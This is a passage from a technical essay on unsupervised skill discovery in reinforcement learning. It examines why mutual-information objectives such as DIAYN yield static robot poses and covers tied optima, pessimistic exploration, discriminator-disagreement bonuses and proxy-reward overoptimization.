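$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_s\rho(s\mid z)\log_2\frac{\rho(s\mid z)}{\rho(s)}\le\log_2 N.$$

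The two sides are equal exactly when no other skill visits the states that skill z visits. Once this holds, moving the skills farther apart adds nothing.

Suppose a robot has two equally likely skills, each of which spreads its time evenly over a strip of floor one metre wide, and the centres of the strips are d metres apart. If d is below 1, the strips overlap, and each skill spends a fraction 1 − d of its time in the overlap. An observer who finds the robot there learns nothing about which skill it is using, while one who finds it elsewhere knows the skill for certain. The mutual information between skill and position is therefore d bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the centres are one metre apart, and moving them further apart, even to a hundred metres, does not increase it.

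*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) says that skills often differ only minutely because of this saturation. It adds that a neural network can easily detect small numerical differences, so saturation comes early. *Constrained Skill Discovery* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about large discriminators. With fifty labels, once the discriminator gives the true label a probability of 99%, the reward is already 5.63 of a possible 5.64 bits per step, so even crossing the room could gain the robot at most another 0.015 bits.

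### Counting the tied skill sets

Scoring skills in the corridor only by their final cell, as VIC does, removes the penalty for shared routes. The agent can end its four moves in any of the five cells. Three equally likely skills reach the maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, whenever they end in three different cells. Stopping at 0, 2 and 4 therefore scores the same as stopping at 0, 1 and 2, although it scored worse under DIAYN's objective.

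The table counts the skill sets that reach the maximum when each skill always ends in the same cell.

| Equally likely skills | Maximum (bits) | Sets that reach it | Sets with a skill that ends in cell 4 | Least distance the farthest skill must go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 cell |
| 3 | 1.585 | 10 | 6 | 2 cells |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 cells |
| 5 | 2.322 | 1 | 1 | 4 cells |
| 6 | 2.252 | 5 | 5 | 4 cells |

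With up to four skills, a set can also reach the maximum if a skill ends at random in one of several cells that no other skill uses. Five skills reach their maximum of 2.322 bits only by covering the whole corridor. A sixth skill has to share a cell with another, which lowers the maximum slightly, but every set that reaches it still covers the whole corridor.

Adding skills therefore favours travel only once the nearby states are full, which can take many skills. In the 10-by-10 grid in *CIC*, four skills reach the full 2 bits in the cells next to the agent. If the agent starts beside the centre of the grid, 59 cells are within five steps, so as many as 59 skills can reach the maximum without going farther, although the far corner is ten steps away.

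Ant allows far more distinct static skills. Even if a discriminator could distinguish only three positions of each of Ant's eight leg joints, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, distinguishable poses. Some would be physically impossible, but the rest would still far outnumber the fifty labels.

*CIC* recommends the forward form of mutual information because its first term directly rewards visiting many states. The choice of form can affect the path that training takes, but both forms have the same maxima, as *CIC*'s appendix confirms for the grid. An agent that maximizes the forward form will probably visit many cells at first, but once it has learned an accurate discriminator, its four skills can again settle in the four neighbouring cells.

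### Continuous states

If positions are continuous and the agent controls them perfectly, any number N of skills can fit into a strip one millimetre long. Each skill ends at its own point, so the mutual information reaches its maximum of exactly log₂ N bits. If the skill label is continuous, the agent can stop at a point proportional to the label, and the mutual information is infinite however short the strip is.

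Noise restores a scale, because the agent can shrink its intended movements but not its errors. Suppose the intended positions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the actual position differs from the intended one by normal noise with standard deviation ν. The information that the position carries about a continuous label is then

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu^2}\right).$$

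If the noise is 0.001 metres, a spread of 0.01 metres carries 3.33 bits and a spread of 1 metre carries 9.97. Travelling farther now raises the score, but each tenfold increase in distance adds only about 3.3 bits.

Eight skills can't use most of this information, because the log₂ N ceiling, which *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) also uses, limits them to 3 bits. If they stop six millimetres apart along a strip about four centimetres long, they already carry 2.99 bits, so spreading them over a whole building would add only 0.01 bits.

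A continuous label seems to avoid this ceiling, and Park and colleagues' Ants had one. But the training objective had a ceiling of its own. For a label z with d dimensions, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the discriminator's predicted label μ(s), the variational lower bound is

$$B=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|z-\mu(s)\|^2\le\frac d2\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With a two-dimensional label, the bound can't exceed 1.44 bits, whatever the true mutual information is. In the example with one-millimetre noise, a spread of one centimetre already gives 99% of the maximum, because μ can multiply small differences between states by as much as it needs to. Park and colleagues point out that μ could simply map the angles of Ant's joints to z.

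Park and colleagues added a limit to the DIAYN reward to stop μ from magnifying small differences. Under this limit, the predicted labels of two states could differ by no more than the distance between the states. Ant still covered little ground. This is not surprising, since a label drawn from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution has an average length of only 1.25. They had also rescaled the states so that one unit was one standard deviation under a random policy, which made 1.25 units easy to cover.

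Atanassov and colleagues combined a similar limit with labels from a disc of radius 50, and compared each label with the robot's displacement. Their four-legged robot learned to walk in many directions and at various speeds. They also rewarded smooth and stable movement, but report that these rewards were not crucial for learning diverse behaviours. When a limit ties labels to distances, larger labels require the robot to travel farther.

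### The posing Ants

In their main experiment, Park and colleagues gave DIAYN plenty of opportunity to learn something better than static poses. They trained each agent for two million episodes of up to 200 steps, repeated every experiment eight times, and searched over discount factors and weights for the randomness bonus. Without hints about which parts of the state mattered, DIAYN, DADS and several other methods still learned static poses.

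Raising the number of label dimensions from two to five did not help. This fits the tied-optimum explanation, which predicts that more skills help only when there are too few nearby states to tell them apart. Eight joint angles provide plenty of nearby states to encode a five-dimensional label.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues measured the distance between the first and last states of an episode, after rescaling each state variable. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this distance was smaller for robots trained with DIAYN or DADS than for robots following a random policy.

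The objective penalizes movement that makes the skills harder to tell apart, and standing still is probably the easiest way for a four-legged robot to avoid such movement. Park and colleagues say the result is natural, because static trajectories are more predictable and so make the label easier to recover. A random policy does drift in ways unrelated to the label, and removing this drift raises the mutual information. But a robot that reliably walks north for one label and south for another is just as predictable as one that holds two poses, so the objective does not favor stillness itself.

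DIAYN's penalty for shared routes probably matters little on an open floor. In a corridor, every skill that goes far has to pass through the cells where the others stop, but here fifty robots can leave in fifty directions and soon be easy to tell apart. If that takes 10 steps of a 200-step episode, they lose about 0.28 of a possible 5.64 bits. Posing robots also need a few steps to get into position, so the difference between posing and walking would be even smaller.

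The appendix measures movement, not mutual information, so it doesn't show that the posing skills had reached the maximum. A tie also can't explain the DADS results in the same way. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS, which maximizes I(S′;Z|S), the information that the next state S′ carries about the label Z once the current state S is known. If each skill holds its own pose, the current state already identifies the label and the next state adds no information. Frozen poses therefore score zero on the exact DADS objective, the lowest possible value.

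DADS trains with an approximate reward. The exact reward would judge how surprising a transition is by averaging over the labels that could plausibly be running in the current state, but Sharma and colleagues average over labels drawn from the skill prior. Suppose the robot is holding the pose for label 7. The learned model may predict that most other labels would move it towards a different pose, so staying still looks distinctive and earns a high reward. If this happened, the DADS poses come from the approximation rather than from a tie in the objective.

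### Hiding the pose from the discriminator

The usual remedy in locomotion experiments is to show the discriminator only the robot's x and y coordinates. In the DIAYN paper, Eysenbach and colleagues describe the general version, in which the discriminator sees some function f(s) of the state. Unlike a renaming, this f throws information away, so

$$I(f(S);Z)\le I(S;Z).$$

Fifty poses on one spot can score 5.64 bits when the discriminator receives the whole state, but they score zero when it receives only the position. Fifty skills that end in different places score the same either way. Restricting the discriminator to position therefore removes the poses from the set of maximizers, and the robot has to move to get any reward.

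Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on a task in which Ant had to visit the corners of a four-metre square in a fixed order. The robot earned one point for coming within half a metre of the next corner. A second policy, which chose a new skill every hundred steps, scored higher with skills trained using a discriminator that received only the robot's centre of mass than with ordinary DIAYN skills.

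The restricted method still maximizes mutual information, with the same kind of discriminator and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. So the algorithm can learn to walk, and rewarding distinguishable skills doesn't by itself prevent walking. Skills become poses when the state includes joint angles, because varying those angles is an easier way to make skills distinguishable.

The inequality also provides a way to test whether the optimum is misspecified. Any skill set that reaches log₂ N on position alone must also reach it on the full state, since the full state carries at least as much information and log₂ N is the ceiling for both. If x-y training produces walking skills that the discriminator identifies almost perfectly, those skills are also close to the maximum of the unrestricted objective. One such set would show that, if labels are equally likely and the goal is floor coverage,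 the optimum in Ant is tied and not misspecified. Plots of walking trajectories show only indirectly that the discriminator can identify the skills, so a direct test would also report the discriminator's score.

Even with an x-y discriminator, skills that stop a few centimetres apart can score as well as skills that stop many metres apart. In Park and colleagues' comparison, the x-y version of DIAYN was among the methods that failed to learn far-reaching locomotion. That version also hid the coordinates from the policy, which encourages the robot to act the same way wherever it is, so the discriminator may not be the only cause of its movement.

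The restriction also requires the designer to know in advance that position matters, and it gives the robot no reason to learn flips or turns on the spot. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) examines where five methods that use mutual information get the rest of their structure. Some imitate recorded motions. The paper's own method uses competitive games, in which skills such as punching and guarding emerge because they help the agent win, while mutual information sorts them under distinct labels.

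### Which maximizer training picks

*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) notes that static skills can satisfy the objective. But they only tie with skills that move farther, and a tie alone doesn't predict that training will produce static ones. In *CIC*'s grid, four skills can be placed in four different cells in 3,921,225 ways, all of which score 2 bits. Only five of these placements keep every skill within one step of the start. If training picked a placement at random, at least one skill would have an 88% chance of being more than five steps away. The explanation therefore depends on Park and colleagues' claim about ease of learning.

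If skills stay static because static skills are easier to learn, they should travel when travelling is easy. Two experiments support this using simulated points, which can't pose and don't have to learn to balance before they move. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave the randomness bonus little weight for their point in a box, the skills moved large distances in different directions. Park and colleagues used a point that could move up to one unit along each axis at every step, and trained the x-y version of DIAYN in ten-step episodes. The point could then reach every test goal up to ten units away along each axis, the farthest it could travel in one training episode. In both cases, skills that stopped much closer together could have been just as easy to tell apart.

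DIAYN's randomness bonus can also break ties. Eysenbach and colleagues describe an even division of a gridworld between the skills as the unique optimum, but their appendix proves only that it is one of the optima. Without the bonus, two skills that stand in different corners do as well as two that each wander over half the grid. With the bonus at full weight, the wandering skills do better. In an 8-by-8 grid with four possible moves, each wandering skill has 1.875 bits of action randomness by the paper's calculation, while a skill that stays in a corner has 1 bit because it can only choose between the two moves that push against a wall.

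The bonus also favors divisions with short borders, because a skill must restrict its moves near a border to avoid crossing it. In a world of rooms joined by narrow doors, the bonus would tend to give each skill its own room. But it rewards random actions, not distance, so a robot can get it by jittering its joints around a recognizable pose without going anywhere. Park and colleagues trained their posing Ants with such a bonus.

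The rules for ending an episode can also affect which skills DIAYN learns. *CIC* compares DIAYN on two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In OpenAI Gym, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, while in DeepMind Control it always lasts 1,000 steps. DIAYN's skills earned substantial task reward in the first version and almost none in the second. When a fall ends the episode, the robot can collect more of DIAYN's positive reward by staying upright. *CIC* treats task reward as a rough measure of diverse behaviour, but an agent that received a constant reward of one per step scored highest in Gym, by learning to stand and balance. Early termination may therefore have taught the robot to stay upright without making its skills much more dynamic.

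Such differences may help explain why Eysenbach and colleagues' Ants walked in curves while Park and colleagues' Ants held static poses. Eysenbach and colleagues used discrete labels and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, while Park and colleagues used continuous labels and episodes of up to 200 steps. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

The untrained policy may have the largest influence, since it determines which states the agent sees first. Campos and colleagues compared trained skills in a maze with the states that a randomly initialized policy reached. The skills visited different parts of the first room but did not go beyond the area the random policy had already covered. A random policy moves a point around the floor, but it mostly makes Ant, a four-legged robot, twitch in place, so the first differences a discriminator can find in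 Ant are probably in posture.

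## When training stops short of the maximum

A tie can explain static skills only if no other skills would score much higher. An agent may also stay near its starting point because training stopped well short of the maximum, even though skills that travel would have scored higher. Strouse and colleagues found such a case in their four-room grid world, where the maximum is easy to calculate. They attribute it to the discriminator, which has no data on states the agent hasn't visited and therefore gives low rewards there.

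### Why new states pay badly

Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills and only the final cell counts, as in VIC. Skills 1 and 2 both end in cell A, and skills 3 and 4 both end in cell B. A discriminator trained on these skills assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two skills that end in a given cell, so every skill earns 1 bit. The agent could do better by sending skill 2 to an unused cell C and skill 4 to another, D, because the final cell would then identify all four skills. But the discriminator has not been trained on C or D. If it assigns equal probability to all four skills there, skills 2 and 4 would earn nothing when they first move.

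| | Current skills | Skills spread over four cells |
|---|---|---|
| True mutual information | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Mean reward from the current discriminator | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Mean reward after retraining the discriminator | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The move doubles the mutual information but halves the reward. To benefit, the agent would have to keep visiting C and D despite the lower reward until the discriminator learned which labels lead there, and reinforcement learning tends to steer it away before that happens. Strouse and colleagues call this problem pessimistic exploration. The reward in a new state starts low and rises only if the agent keeps going there, whereas in the usual exploration problem a good reward already exists and the agent hasn't found it yet.

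The loss is larger with more labels. With 128 labels, two skills that share a cell still earn 6 bits each. If one of them moves to a new cell, its reward drops to 0, then rises to only 7 bits once the discriminator learns to identify the skill there.

Campos and colleagues reach the same conclusion for both forms of the mutual information, assuming perfect estimates for the states that the agent has visited. With N labels, a known state can give a reward of up to log N, while a new state gives zero. In the reverse form, the reward in new states is zero because they assume that the discriminator guesses evenly among the labels there. If it instead had an extra class for unfamiliar states, the reward there would fall towards minus infinity. In the forward form, the reward compares a state's likelihood under the true label with its average likelihood over all labels. In a state that no skill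 has visited, these likelihoods are all equally close to zero, so their ratio is one and the reward is zero.

### Rewarding disagreement between discriminators

A discriminator can be unsure which skill led to a state for two reasons. Several skills may visit that state (aleatoric uncertainty), or the discriminator may have too little data (epistemic uncertainty). The agent can reduce aleatoric uncertainty only by changing its skills, while epistemic uncertainty goes away if the agent returns to the state often enough. The ordinary reward is low in both cases, even though only the first is a problem with the skills themselves.

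To tell the two apart, Strouse and colleagues train several discriminators on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the discriminators should agree, even if they agree that the label is uncertain. Where data are scarce, their guesses should differ. With K discriminators q₁ to q_K, the agent receives a bonus of

$$r_{\text{bonus}}(s)=H\!\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i(\cdot\mid s)\right]-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}H\big[q_i(\cdot\mid s)\big].$$

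This is the entropy of the average guess minus the average entropy of the guesses, and it is never negative. It estimates how much information the true label would give about the discriminators' weights. The method is called DISDAIN, for "discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward".

Suppose there are two discriminators and four labels. In a familiar state that skills 1 and 2 share, both discriminators output (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). The average prediction and each discriminator's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus is zero. In a new state, one discriminator might assign probability 1 to label 1 and the other might assign probability 1 to label 2. The average prediction is still (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), but each discriminator's prediction has zero entropy, so the bonus is 1 bit. The ordinary reward uses the average prediction, so for skills 1 and 2 it is the same in both states.

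The bonus depends on the discriminators starting with different predictions. If they all assigned equal probability to every skill in a new state, they would agree and the bonus would be zero, even though none of them had data from that state.

### Four Rooms

The grid world, Four Rooms, has 104 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and takes 20 steps, enough to reach every cell but one. At each step it moves in one of four directions or stays put. The discriminator receives only the final cell, and the agent has 128 equally likely skill labels, more than the number of cells it can reach. Strouse and colleagues used two discriminators and gave the bonus a weight of 10. Two discriminators can disagree by at most 1 bit, so the bonus for a new cell could reach 10 bits, more than the 7-bit reward for a perfectly recognized skill.

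The results are averages over the ten best of 20 training runs for each method. Without the bonus, agents never learned more than 30 effective skills and hardly left the first room. With it, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, reaching about 90 in the best runs. A control with two discriminators but no bonus did only slightly better than the ordinary method, so the gain came mainly from the bonus and not from more accurate predictions.

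A simpler bonus of 1/√n for ending in a cell for the nth time worked about as well. Both bonuses slowed learning and made the results vary more between runs.

The agents also had to reach specified goals without further training. For each reachable cell, Strouse and colleagues used the discriminator to choose the skill most likely to lead there, then ran that skill for one episode. Agents with more effective skills reached more of the goals, as expected, since an agent whose skills end reliably in 30 cells can reach at most 29% of the 103 goals.

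### How far the agents were from the maximum

With 128 labels and 103 reachable cells, some skills have to share. The best arrangement spreads them as evenly as possible, so that 78 cells have one skill each and 25 cells have two. A skill with its own cell earns 7 bits and a skill that shares earns 6, which gives a maximum of

$$\frac{78\times 7+50\times 6}{128}=6.61\text{ bits}.$$

| | Effective skills | Mutual information (bits) |
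|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | under 30 | under 4.91 |
| Best runs with the bonus | about 90 | about 6.49 |
| Exact optimum | 98 | 6.61 |

The first two rows are estimates of the variational bound, calculated from the discriminator's rewards, so low values could mean that the discriminator was bad. In Four Rooms, the agents' final positions make this unlikely. The mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of cells in which the skills end, so skills that end in 30 cells carry at most 4.91 bits, and skills that end in 40 carry at most 5.32, however good the discriminator is. The agents that stayed near the first room had therefore not reached the optimum of their objective.

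With this many labels, an agent can reach the maximum only if its skills end in every reachable cell. So if the goal is coverage, the optimum is neither misspecified nor tied, and better maximization must eventually lead the agent through all four rooms. With only 20 labels, skills could reach the maximum without leaving the first room, so the optimum would be tied.

The skill counts may be too high because negative skill rewards were replaced with zero during training. Strouse and colleagues found that this generally helped, and it softens the penalty for wrong guesses in new states. They first justified it as a way to tighten the bound, then corrected themselves. If all skills are identical, for example, the true mutual information is zero, but a discriminator that makes confident random guesses will sometimes be right, so the average reward is positive when wrong guesses score zero. The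 spread of final positions is better evidence that the bonus worked.

### Atari games and larger mazes

Strouse and colleagues also tested DISDAIN on 57 Atari games, with 64 labels, 20-step skills and 40 discriminators. The table shows how many games each addition improved over ordinary skill learning.

| | Games with more effective skills | Games with over 5 more | Games with over 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
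| Disagreement bonus | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Several discriminators, no bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 28 | 2 | 1 |

Random network distillation is a common exploration bonus. The agent trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, random network, and receives a reward in states where the copy is poor, which tend to be new. Here it improved results in about half the games, no better than chance. When the bonus was weighted heavily enough to be comparable to the skill reward, the agents learned fewer skills than without it. Strouse and colleagues suggest that such bonuses suit tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the skill reward changes throughout training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the counting bonus in Four Rooms didn't depend on the discriminator either, and it still worked.

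Nobody knows the maximum mutual information for these games, so we can't tell how far short training fell. Learning more skills didn't always make the agent move around more. In six games where the player character's position is easy to track, DISDAIN increased the number of positions visited per episode in two, *Hero* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and made little difference in the other four.

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared DISDAIN with DIAYN in mazes, using a simulated point and the Ant robot. In the Ant mazes, the discriminators received only the robot's x and y coordinates, so poses could not earn reward. The table gives the percentage of a 10-by-10 grid that the skills reached, averaged over ten runs. "Guided skills" is Kim and colleagues' own method.

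| Maze | DIAYN | DISDAIN | Guided skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Y-shaped | 70 | 87 | 99 |
| Point, W-shaped | 72 | 85 | 98 |
| Point, S-shaped | 53 | 61 | 89 |
| Point, bottlenecks | 52 | 62 | 86 |
| Ant, no inner walls | 73 | 70 | 99 |
| Ant, U-shaped | 47 | 46 | 68 |
| Ant, Π-shaped | 23 | 23 | 39 |

DISDAIN helped the point agent but not Ant. Kim and colleagues argue that the bonus runs out because the first skills to reach a new region provide the data that make the discriminators agree. Later skills then find no bonus there, so nothing rewards them for leaving the region they already share. Kim and colleagues' own method looks for the skill that ends closest to unexplored territory. It takes random steps from the end of each skill and chooses the skill whose steps lead to the most isolated state as a guide. The method then penalizes skills that the discriminator recognizes poorly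 for acting differently from the guide. The penalty disappears once those skills have followed the guide into the new region and become recognizable.

In another experiment, new skills added to older algorithms during training settled in states that existing skills already occupied, which lowered the discriminator's accuracy without improving coverage. This result is expected if training fell short of the maximum. If the existing skills had been at one of several tied optima that left nearby states unused, the new skills should have been able to find those states.

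### Better maximization or a new objective?

An agent with an exploration bonus maximizes a different reward, so its extra skills could come from the new reward rather than from maximizing the original one better. Strouse and colleagues counted skills using only the ordinary skill reward, without the bonus. The bonus also faded during training. In Four Rooms, it first encouraged the agent to visit everything new. Halfway through, it formed a checkerboard pattern as the agent spaced out its skills, and by the end it had almost vanished. In the Atari games, it also usually dominated early and faded as the skills settled.

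By the end of training, the Four Rooms agents with a bonus were maximizing almost the same reward as agents without one, and the best agent with a bonus came within about 0.12 bits of the maximum. The bonus changed the course of training and led the agents to a better solution to the original problem.

A temporary bonus can still determine which of several solutions with equal mutual information the agent learns. With 20 labels in Four Rooms, a bonus might lead the agent into the other rooms early on, and the agent might stay there after the bonus is removed. Its coverage would improve while its mutual information stayed the same. Unless mutual information also rises, then, more travel after adding a bonus is not evidence that training had stopped short of the maximum. The coverage figures from Kim and colleagues' mazes don't show whether mutual information rose.

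### Exploring before learning skills

Campos and colleagues attribute poor coverage to agents that keep reinforcing the states they already know. Existing methods estimate all the necessary probabilities from the states that the current skills visit. But the current skills visit states where they have earned high rewards, so the estimates say little about anything else. Their method, Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), breaks this loop by dividing the work into three stages:

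1. Collect states from the whole environment, usually spread as evenly as possible.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to sort these states into as many groups as there are skills.
3. Train the policy with the reward log q(s|z), which is high when the agent is in a state typical of the group for its label.

The reward in the third stage is fixed, so a state doesn't pay less because the policy has never been there.

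Campos and colleagues tested EDL on a simulated point in several mazes, with ten skills and 50-step episodes. In a square maze, agents trained with the ordinary methods never reached the right-hand side, while EDL's skills covered the maze. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left completely changed the skills that the ordinary methods found but hardly affected EDL's. An exploration algorithm collected the states in both mazes, but it failed in a harder maze with bottlenecks, so the researchers had to supply valid positions from all over that maze. The reward there depended on straight-line distance, so the agent could get stuck behind a wall close to its target, and the researchers needed an additional training technique to free it.

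The ordinary agents may have reached the maximum even though EDL had better coverage. With ten labels, the maximum is only 3.32 bits, and one room may have enough space for ten distinguishable skills. By the end of training in the bottleneck maze, the reverse-form agent's discriminator had divided the floor into one region per skill, and a skill earned the full reward just by entering its region. This looks more like a tied optimum, in which sets of skills with different coverage score equally, than a failure to reach the maximum.

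The discriminator had also extended these regions to parts of the maze that no skill had visited. It therefore didn't assign equal probability to every skill in new states, as the theoretical analysis assumes. A skill could have earned a high reward in the unexplored part of its own region, but it would have gained little by going there because the reward was already as high near the start. In the forward version, too, some skills would have earned their highest reward in unexplored places. Campos and colleagues note that this contradicts their analysis and attribute it to the assumption that each skill's states follow a normal distribution.

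Pessimistic exploration was clearly a problem in Four Rooms, where the agent had more labels than cells. The evidence that it was a problem is much weaker in a continuous maze with ten labels.

### A discriminator for each candidate

*Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025) gives a more general diagnosis. The usual training loop fits the discriminator to the current skills, then uses it to evaluate changes to them. The bound may therefore be tight for the current skills but loose for a different skill set, even in familiar states. Suppose skill 1 goes left and skill 2 goes right. If they swap destinations, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but a discriminator fitted confidently to the old arrangement will give both skills a huge penalty. An agent may need to make changes like this to free up space for more skills.

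Levy and colleagues therefore give the discriminator the proposed policy as an input, so that it can estimate each skill set's mutual information under that skill set's own probabilities. One network outputs all the weights of the skill policy, between 392 and 776 depending on the task. A discriminator that took so many inputs would be impractical, so the method trains a small discriminator and a value estimate for each weight, to learn how the bound changes when only that weight changes, and then combines these estimates to update the whole policy.

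They compared it with VIC, with DIAYN, and with a version of their own method that lacked only the policy-dependent discriminator. The agents learned skills of seven steps, with continuous labels, in simple rooms. These are the resulting lower bounds, converted from nats to bits:

| Task | Full method | Without the policy-dependent discriminator | VIC | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, position as coordinates | 11.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | −0.6 |
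| Same, with two random numbers added | 11.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 | −0.6 |
| Room, position as an image | 8.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Pushing an object, shown as an image | 9.2 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

In the first room, this is the difference between about 2,980 effective skills and 60. The full method and its reduced version have the same objective, so a new objective can't explain the difference between them. When the position is given as an image, the reduced version also does better than VIC, so other parts of the method must help too.

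These numbers are lower bounds, and the low ones could be far below the true values. Mutual information can't be negative, so DIAYN's negative scores show that its discriminator was poor but not how similar its skills were. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from their discriminators. The labels are also continuous, so unlike in Four Rooms, there is no calculated maximum to compare with.

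Levy and colleagues present their results as a reply to researchers, including Park and colleagues, who doubt that mutual information can produce large skill sets in continuous environments. The results support them in a room, where the plots show skills ending all over the reachable area. But the agent there is a point with no body to pose, so its skills can only become more distinguishable by ending in more places. The method also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, which is hard to learn for complicated robots. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) uses a similar architecture to try to measure an agent's skills without a full simulator.

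### How much mutual information can be verified

To apply the shortfall explanation to a particular robot, one has to know how much mutual information its skills have. In general, large values are impossible to verify from a reasonable number of samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the underlying distribution. They prove that, with N of at least 50, such a method will report no more than

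$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

at least 96% of the time. The reason is that rare events can greatly change an information measure without appearing in the data. An event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N samples, so a cautious estimate has to allow for it. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the rule of thumb that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. At 8 nats that means about 3,000 samples, and at 16 nats about 9 million.

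For skills with discrete labels, this limit hardly matters. Fifty equally likely labels carry at most 3.9 nats, and the maximum in Four Rooms is 4.6 nats, while the theorem allows 12.8 nats with only 50 samples. The theorem also covers only methods that must work for every possible distribution, whereas the designer of a skill-learning agent knows the distribution of labels. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) notes that a discriminator-style bound is easy to estimate when the relevant entropy is known. Here that entropy is H(Z), so only the discriminator's average loss, −E[log q(z|s)], has to be estimated.

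McAllester and Stratos show that the error in estimating such a loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, however large the mutual information is. If the loss on a single sample never exceeds F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Suppose a discriminator has finished training and gives every label a probability of at least 0.001, so that F is about 10 bits. If we estimate its loss from the final states of 10,000 new episodes, the estimate is within 0.16 bits of the true value with 99% confidence. That would be precise enough to detect the 1.7-bit gap in Four Rooms.

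Some methods instead use a contrastive bound, which scores how well a network can match each state to its own label among K candidates. Poole and colleagues explain that this bound can't exceed log K, which is 7 bits, or 4.85 nats, for 128 candidates. McAllester and Stratos tested a contrastive estimator with 128 samples at a time on data with a true mutual information of 106 nats. Its estimate was 4.85 nats, while an estimate based on the difference between two entropies was 104 nats.

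Proving a shortfall requires an upper bound on the mutual information, and these are all lower bounds. In Four Rooms, counting the final cells gives an upper bound, but Ant has over a hundred continuous state variables, so there is nothing comparable to count. The best available test would be to freeze the posing skills and train a large new discriminator on them until it stopped improving. If its lower bound reached 5.5 bits, out of a possible 5.64 for fifty labels, a shortfall could not explain the poses. If it stalled at 3 bits, a shortfall would be likely but not certain. According to Levy and colleagues, papers on skill discovery, including the original DIAYN paper, don't report the mutual information of the learned skills.

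## Whether more optimization makes the skills worse

In Four Rooms, agents that came closer to the maximum mutual information also reached more of the goals. If overoptimization causes static skills, the skills must eventually become less useful as mutual information keeps rising. Testing this requires measuring both usefulness and mutual information throughout the same training run.

### How the true reward can rise and then fall

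Karwowski and colleagues studied ordinary reward functions by training agents on a proxy reward and recording the true reward as they increased the optimization pressure, which is how strictly the agent maximizes the proxy. In one version, the agent maximizes the proxy plus α times the randomness of its actions, and the pressure is λ = e^(−α). As the pressure rises from near 0 to near 1, the agent goes from acting at random to maximizing only the proxy. They define normalized drop height as the fall in rescaled true return from its peak to its value at the highest pressure.

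The experiments covered 30,400 cases across grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated environments, and the true return dropped in 19.3% of them. This percentage depends on the mix of proxies. Each proxy blended the true reward with a second random reward, so some were nearly right and others had little to do with the goal.

The drop has a geometric cause. Suppose an agent can divide its time among rooms A, B and C in any proportion. The proxy reward per unit of time is 3 in A, 2 in B and 0 in C, while the designer values the same time at 2, 3 and 0. The agent starts with a third of its time in each room and always shifts its time in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

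| | Time in A, B, C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No time left in C | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 |

At first the agent gains mainly by spending less time in C, which has no value under either reward. Once it spends no time there, it has reached the boundary of the polytope of possible occupancies and can't continue in the same direction. It then moves along the boundary, where it can raise the proxy only by shifting time from B to A. The true reward is higher in B than in A, so the true return falls.

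Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses the angle θ between the two rewards, measured after removing any part of them that no policy can affect. Training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Here θ is 38 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.16 per unit on the first leg and 0.71 on the second, so training stops exactly at the turn.

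### Why mutual information is a different kind of proxy

This account assumes that the proxy is linear in occupancy, meaning that an hour in room A adds the same reward however the agent spends the rest of its time. Mutual information is not linear in occupancy. Eysenbach and colleagues write it as the average KL divergence between each skill's occupancy and the mean occupancy of all the skills, so the value of visiting a state depends on how often the other skills visit it. There is therefore no fixed reward vector, and so no fixed angle between the proxy and the true reward.

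The polytope picture still applies for short stretches of training, while the discriminator stays fixed. Each skill then has an ordinary reward for each state, log q(z|s) − log p(z), and can run into a boundary as the agent above did. But the rewards change each time the discriminator updates. The stopping rule also relies on the proxy rising more and more slowly, whereas mutual information can rise faster as skills separate. So the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often skill learning overoptimizes, and the stopping rule isn't guaranteed to work there.

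### Two paths to the same optimum in the corridor

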